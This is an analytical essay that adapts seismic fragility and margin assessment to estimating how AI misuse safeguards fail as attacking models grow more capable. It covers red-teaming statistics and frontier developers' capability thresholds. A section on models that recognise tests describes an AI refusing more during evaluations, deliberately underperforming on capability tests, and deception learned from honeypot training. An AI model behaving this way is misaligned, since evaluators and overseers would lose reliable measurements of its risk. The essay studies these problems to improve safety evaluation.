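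After an earthquake, engineers know how strong the shaking was and can inspect every component, including those that held. The NRC required Dominion to prove that the earthquake had caused no functional damage to North Anna's safety systems before the reactors could restart. A developer can search its logs after a misuse incident, but it may not recognise every failure. Finding 20 failures among 10,000 harmful attempts would mean a failure rate of 0.2% if the developer found them all, but 2% if it found only one in ten.

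Red-teaming gives the evaluator more control, but capability is harder to vary than shaking. A laboratory can test the same type of pump at accelerations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 g. To test how a safeguard performs when the model it guards is more capable, an evaluator has to use a different model, which usually comes with different safeguards.

Evaluators also have few models to test. Suppose the median capacity of safeguards varies from model to model with a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.7, about a factor of two. With three models, the standard error of the average is $0.7/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.4$, so the estimated median could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, no matter how many times evaluators test each model.

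### Models that recognise a test

A pump responds the same way to a shaking table as to an earthquake with the same motion, but a language model may refuse more readily when a request looks like a test than it would in ordinary use. If its true failure probability is $p$, and it identifies a share $r$ of the tests and refuses in all of those, the measured failure rate is $p(1-r)$.

This can hide a rising curve. Suppose the true failure rates of three increasingly capable models are 10%, 20% and 40%, and they recognise none, half and 80% of the tests. The measured rates are 10%, 10% and 8%, so the safeguard seems to improve slightly with capability, although it fails four times as often with the most capable model as with the least. A model that deliberately does badly in capability tests would cause a different error, because its failures would be plotted at too low a capability. Separate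 filters that only score text shouldn't have either problem.

Training can make a model better at recognizing tests. Developers sometimes use honeypot tests, which put a model in a simulated situation where it might gain something by deceiving its trainers. The engineer in MIRI's essay warns that training a model to pass these tests also rewards it for getting better at deception, which hides failures that used to be evident. Evaluators could check whether a model recognizes tests by making the same harmful requests progressively more realistic. If the failure rate rises, the earlier tests were probably too easy to spot.

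### Beyond the strongest model tested

The capability levels that matter most for the total risk may be ones that no existing model has reached. Suppose evaluators test a safeguard 20 times against each of three attacking models, with time horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the safeguard fails 0, 1 and 4 times. At least three lognormal curves fit these results tolerably well:

| Curve | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
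|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failures | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Steep (median 24 hours, $\beta = 0.47$) | 0.007% | 1.0% | 19% | 73% | 98% |
| Middle (median 32 hours, $\beta = 0.8$) | 0.5% | 4.2% | 19% | 50% | 81% |
| Gradual (median 40 hours, $\beta = 1.05$) | 1.4% | 6.3% | 19% | 42% | 67% |

The observed results are only about twice as likely under the middle curve as under the steep one, and the gradual curve fits almost as well as the middle. At 32 hours, one doubling beyond the data, the predictions range from 42% to 73%. Even at 4 hours, which the evaluators tested, the predictions of the steep and gradual curves differ by a factor of 200, and 20 tests are far too few to reveal the difference.

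A single result strongly influences the fit. Without the one failure at 8 hours, the best-fitting curve would be a vertical step at 16 hours, and the prediction for 32 hours would be certain failure. A Bayesian prior would soften the step, but the prediction would then depend heavily on the prior. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues derive their prior from the distribution of shaking they expect at the site. The AI counterpart is the capability distribution, which is largely a matter of judgement.

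Earthquake engineers have a milder version of this problem. When the French pipe's curve was plotted against peak ground acceleration, even the strongest simulated earthquakes broke the pipe only about 70% of the time, so the top of the curve remained unknown. The data in the AI example stop lower, at 20%.

Engineers can scale up a recorded earthquake to imitate a stronger one. Similarly, evaluators can give today's attacking model more computing power, better tools or hints from an expert to imitate its successor. Mai and colleagues scaled their earthquakes by no more than 25%, because the error tends to grow with scaling. The imitation of a future model probably also becomes less accurate the more help evaluators give the present one.

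### When nothing fails

If a safeguard survives every test, evaluators can still put an upper limit on its failure probability $p$. It survives $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 3,000 tests without a failure. The 20 tests at 4 hours in the example only rule out failure rates above about 14%.

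The attempts in red-teaming are rarely independent. A tester who has an idea will usually try it in many wordings, and if the idea is bad, most of them will fail together. When attempts come in groups of $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose 300 attempts consist of 10 methods in 30 wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same method. They count as about 19 independent tests, and the upper limit on the chance of success rises from 1% to roughly 15%. Red-team members also share ideas, so the correlated groups are larger than they look. Testers learn from failed attempts, so a long run of failures doesn't mean that the next attempt has the same low chance of success.

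The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. It does not cover a real attacker who has a method that none of the testers thought of, however many tests they ran.

### Are the numbers too precise?

The example curve, with its median of 32 hours and spread of 0.8, rests on five failures, so it is less certain than those figures suggest. Wisakanto and colleagues' preference for wide bands therefore seems sensible. MIRI's essay describes a similar practice at refineries, where assessors who have to compare hundreds or thousands of risks often round each probability to within a factor of ten.

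The precision needed depends on the decision. At 32 hours, all three curves predict failure rates between 10% and 100%, and a developer would probably need better safeguards whether the true rate was 42% or 73%. At 4 hours, the curves fall into different bands. For 10,000 attempts, the steep curve predicts fewer than one failure on average and the gradual curve predicts about 140. A band wide enough to include both would reflect the uncertainty but would be of little use to someone planning for that many attempts.

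The best argument for explicit curves is that they show where people disagree. Two analysts might both call the risk from a 32-hour model "high" without noticing that one is picturing the steep curve and the other the gradual one. Once they write down their numbers, they can see that one expects about 15 failures in another 20 tests against such a model, while the other expects about 8. The engineer in MIRI's essay knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Outsiders who think the companies are taking too much risk therefore can't tell which assumption they disagree with.

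This argument works only if analysts publish the whole range of curves. Averaging the three with equal weights gives a failure probability of 0.6% at 4 hours, and three-quarters of that figure comes from the gradual curve. Someone who sees only the average can't know that it depends mainly on one of the three assumptions.

### What would settle a curve

The most useful experiment would keep one safeguard fixed and test it against successive attacking models. A developer would keep the guarded model and its filters unchanged, and evaluators would use the same requests, scoring rules and computing budget each time. Any change in the failure rate would then come from the attackers. Models with published weights are easy to preserve, but the developer of a closed model has to keep the old version available to evaluators.

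New attacking models may have learned published ways around the old safeguard from their training data. This knowledge helps them attack but isn't general capability, so evaluators should also include a safeguard whose weaknesses have stayed secret. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the guarded model improves. To find out, a developer would have to apply the same safety training and filters to models of different capability and test them against the same attackers.

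The tests should include capability levels on both sides of the median, as in the pipe study. In the example, 20 tests at 32 hours would probably be enough to tell the steep curve from the gradual one. Distinguishing the middle curve from the gradual one would take nearly 300 independent tests at that level. Repeating the experiment with several safeguards would show how much their medians vary.

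Analysts could also publish their prediction for the next model before anyone tests it. New frontier models appear every few months, so analysts would soon learn how good the prediction was. Earthquake engineers have to wait much longer to check theirs. Dominion's licensing supervisor told the NRC that North Anna was the first plant to shut down because of an earthquake that exceeded its design level.

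## Could a capability margin serve without a full risk estimate?

KERENA is a boiling water reactor design that has no hazard curve because it wasn't made for a particular site. Engineers at the nuclear company AREVA still wanted to know whether it would survive an earthquake beyond its design level. In *PSA-based seismic margin assessment of a NPP with advanced passive safety features*, Pellissetti and Dirksen used a seismic margin assessment, which estimates how much shaking a plant can withstand with high confidence but not how often such shaking occurs. An AI version would need neither the capability distribution nor the top of the fragility curve, which are the hardest parts to estimate.

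The engineers first choose a review-level earthquake. KERENA's design level is 0.25 g, and they set the review level 40% higher, at 0.35 g. They then compare it with each component's HCLPF capacity, the shaking at which they are 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 5%:

$$\text{HCLPF} = A_m \exp\left(-1.65\,(\beta_R + \beta_U)\right)$$

The formula comes from taking the family of fragility curves, setting the confidence level to 95% and the failure probability to 5%, and solving for the acceleration. For the component with a median of 0.9 g and spreads of 0.25 and 0.35, the HCLPF capacity is 0.33 g. On the mean curve, its failure probability at that acceleration is about 1%. Anup and Talaat's *An Improved Hybrid Method to Develop Seismic Fragilities* describes a quicker procedure in which engineers estimate the 1% point from fixed rules and treat it as the HCLPF capacity.

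A simple rule gives a combination of components the lowest of their HCLPF capacities if any one failure is enough to cause the accident, and the highest if all of them have to fail. In one of KERENA's accident sequences, core damage requires both the powered heat-removal system and the containment cooling condensers to fail. The condensers' capacity is 0.48 g on hard soil, so the pair's capacity is at least that high, however weak the powered system is.

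Taking the highest value is safe even if the failures are dependent, because two components can't fail together more often than the stronger one fails alone. Taking the lowest value is less safe, because if ten components each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%.

### A safeguard rated at five hours

The safeguard in the combined example had a median capacity of 32 hours and a spread of about 0.8. Suppose that spread combines $\beta_R = 0.5$ for differences between attempts and $\beta_U = 0.62$ for lack of knowledge. Its HCLPF capacity is then $32 \times \exp(-1.65 \times 1.12)$, or about 5 hours, nearly three doublings below the median.

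Five hours is a cautious rating, because even on the mean curve a model with a six-hour horizon has only about a 2% chance of defeating the safeguard. But a model with a 16-hour horizon is well beyond the rating. At 16 hours the failure probability is 8% on the middle curve and 19% on the mean curve, and the developer can be 95% confident only that the true value is below 74%.

| Case | Median (hours) | $\beta_R$ | $\beta_U$ | HCLPF capacity (hours) |
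|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 32 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| Half the lack of knowledge | 32 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 8.4 |
| No lack of knowledge | 32 | 0.5 | 0 | 14 |
| Stronger safeguard | 102 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 16 |

The first three rows describe the same safeguard. More tests could raise its rating from 5 hours to 8 without any change to the safeguard, which gives developers a reason to test. But even perfect knowledge would raise the rating only to 14 hours. Unless the tests also showed that the median was higher than 32 hours, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguard before it could cover a 16-hour model.

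Evaluators could also establish a rating directly, without estimating a median or a spread. If 59 independent attacks using a 16-hour model all fail, evaluators can be 95% confident that the safeguard's failure probability at that capability level is below 5%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the curve and no data from stronger models, but the attacks have to be realistic and independent. The 300 attempts in the earlier red-teaming example wouldn't be enough, because they counted as about 19 tests.

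The combination rule also applies to a whole route to harm. With the same spreads, the two harm steps in the combined example have HCLPF capacities of 2.5 and 10 hours. An attacker has to get past the safeguard and complete both steps, so the route is rated at 10 hours. If attackers could reach the same harm by another route rated at 7 hours, the rating for the harm would be 7 hours.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

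Most frontier developers already base decisions on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR comparison in which nine of twelve developers' policies contained such thresholds.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, sets "critical capability levels" for severe harm and adds lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. Google treats the risk from a model that reaches none of these levels as acceptable and requires a safeguard assessment for a model that reaches any of them. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still uses both kinds of level.

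Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced plans to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, a level that requires stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached version 3.3 on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The first version tied each capability level to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't implement them in time. Version 3.0, a rewrite from February 2026, introduced reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. Capability thresholds remain, and version 3.3 revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.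 Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 had no threshold for cyberattacks.

In each of these frameworks, a requirement applies once a model crosses a threshold, but the probability of safeguard failure rises gradually. The example safeguard fails 17% of the time with a 15-hour model and 21% with a 17-hour model. With a threshold at 16 hours, the requirement would apply only to the 17-hour model.

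It can also be hard to tell which side of a threshold a model is on. thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment couldn't rule out various thresholds. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Developers already use capability margins to some extent. Google sets alert thresholds designed to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools on 7 August, when it knew only that the model might be Critical. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the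 thresholds.

A margin stated as a number can look more precise than the evidence behind it. Anthropic's first policy set its buffer at a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company admitted that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, because it couldn't predict the buffer confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

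All these buffers describe how close a model is to a dangerous level, whereas an HCLPF capacity would measure the strength of the safeguard. For example, a developer could state that its cyber safeguards are rated at 5 hours for a certain type of attacker. Outsiders could then see at once that a 16-hour model exceeds that rating, and could ask for the tests behind it.

### Keeping the margin current

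KERENA's review level can stay at 0.35 g because earthquakes aren't getting stronger. If the horizons of AI models double every four months, a 40% margin lasts less than two months. The counterpart of the review-level earthquake should therefore be a forecast of the capability the safeguard will face just before the next review:

$$c_{\text{review}} = c_{\text{now}} \times 2^{T/D}$$

$T$ is the time until the review and $D$ is the doubling time. Suppose a developer has a 16-hour model and reviews its safeguards every six months. The review level is 29 hours if the doubling time is seven months and 45 hours if it is four months. With the original spreads, the safeguard would need a median capacity of about 180 hours in the first case and 290 hours in the second. No current test could confirm medians that high, although evaluators could still check the rating directly as stronger models arrived.

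More frequent reviews reduce the requirement. With a four-month doubling, reviewing every three months would lower the review level from 45 to 27 hours. Google's framework lets the company evaluate more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress makes the safety buffer inadequate. For a model that is already public and doesn't change, the forecast only has to cover improvements in attackers' tools and methods.

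### How many attempts?

During one phase of refuelling, a single failure, such as the collapse of the control room building, could damage KERENA's core. The phase is so short that a strong earthquake is far more likely to happen at some other time. Pellissetti and Dirksen note that a seismic PRA accounts for the phase's duration but a margin assessment doesn't.

An AI capability margin has the same gap, because a safeguard gets the same rating whether it protects a service for 50 vetted testers or one for millions of customers.

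The 5% failure probability in the definition also suits earthquakes better than misuse. At the site in the first worked example, shaking above the component's HCLPF capacity of 0.33 g happens about once in 12,000 years. An AI safeguard may face its rated load in every misuse attempt, so analysts would probably want a stricter definition. Requiring 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1% would lower the example safeguard's rating from 5 hours to 2.5.

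Risk estimates can account for the number of attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. The paper recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

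In the combined example, suppose the harm is a type of fraud, and the developer expects attackers to make 1,000 attempts a year with a new model and accepts at most ten successes. The success rate can then be at most 1%, which the three curves reach at a horizon of about 19 hours, so the developer sets its capability threshold there. If it expected 10,000 attempts, the threshold would be about 13 hours.

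A tenfold error in the number of attempts moves the threshold by only about a third, which is about two and a half months of progress if capability doubles every four months. Because success rises so steeply with capability, a very rough estimate of risk can still give a usable threshold. Dependence between the hurdles matters somewhat more. If they were fully dependent, the threshold for 1,000 attempts would fall from 19 hours to 10. An error that scales all three median capacities equally changes the threshold by the same proportion, so halving them halves the threshold.

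Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds because these concern the harm itself, while capability is only a proxy for it. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. And setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

They still don't want risk estimates to settle decisions. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about malicious actors and society's weak points. Measurements of capability are much less uncertain. Choosing the acceptable level of risk is also difficult. Across industries and countries, limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a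 million to one in a hundred billion.

Under their compromise, a company could keep a capability threshold even if its risk estimate suggests that the threshold allows too much risk, because the capability is valuable or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest some checks, such as requiring the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the decision.

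### Curves that don't rise

A margin makes sense only if failures become more likely as capability rises. The flat safeguard in the combined example failed 27.4% of the time at every capability level, so it has no HCLPF capacity. The safeguard that improved with the model failed 50% of the time at 8 hours, and putting that median into the formula gives a rating of 1.3 hours. But this safeguard fails less often against more capable models. We can be confident that its failure probability is below 5% only above about 51 hours, so it needs a minimum capability instead of a maximum.

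For refusals, analysts could define the margin as a capability gap between attacker and target. On the median line that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, the attack success rate falls to 1% when the attacker's odds of a correct answer are about a ninth of the target's. The lognormal version of the same curve gives about a sixth, so the margin depends on the choice of curve in the range where the data are poorest.

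Some failures don't depend on the load. *Seismic Quantification Enhancements for getting CDF/LERF Distribution from the Point Estimates Results* (Coman, 2014) works through an invented plant in which some equipment fails for reasons unrelated to the earthquake and operators can sometimes recover from failures. The plant's HCLPF capacity was 0.33 g with both effects included and 0.27 g with neither. Including operator recovery but ignoring the unrelated failures would make the plant look safer than it is. Similarly, a developer that relies on banning attackers quickly should also allow for stolen accounts and filters that someone switched off by mistake.

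### Optimistic spreads

A developer can also raise a rating by claiming smaller spreads. With a median of 32 hours and spreads of 0.2 each, the same safeguard that was rated at 5 hours has an HCLPF capacity of 16.5 hours, just enough to cover the 16-hour model. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to produce low risk estimates and can use the uncertainty to make them look plausible, and the same incentive applies to spreads. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors.

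When seismic engineers lack detailed calculations, they use generic spreads that are deliberately cautious. A regulator could similarly set minimum spreads and let developers use lower ones only with strong evidence. If the minimum for each spread were 0.4, a safeguard would need a median capacity at least 3.7 times the horizon of the model it protects.

Anup and Talaat found that the quick procedure's fixed rules can overestimate capacity when the load varies much more than the component's strength. Their improved version calculates the median explicitly, derives the spreads from the median and the 1% point, and checks that the spreads aren't too small. Attackers differ greatly in skill and tools, so AI safeguards may often face the conditions in which the quick procedure is least reliable.
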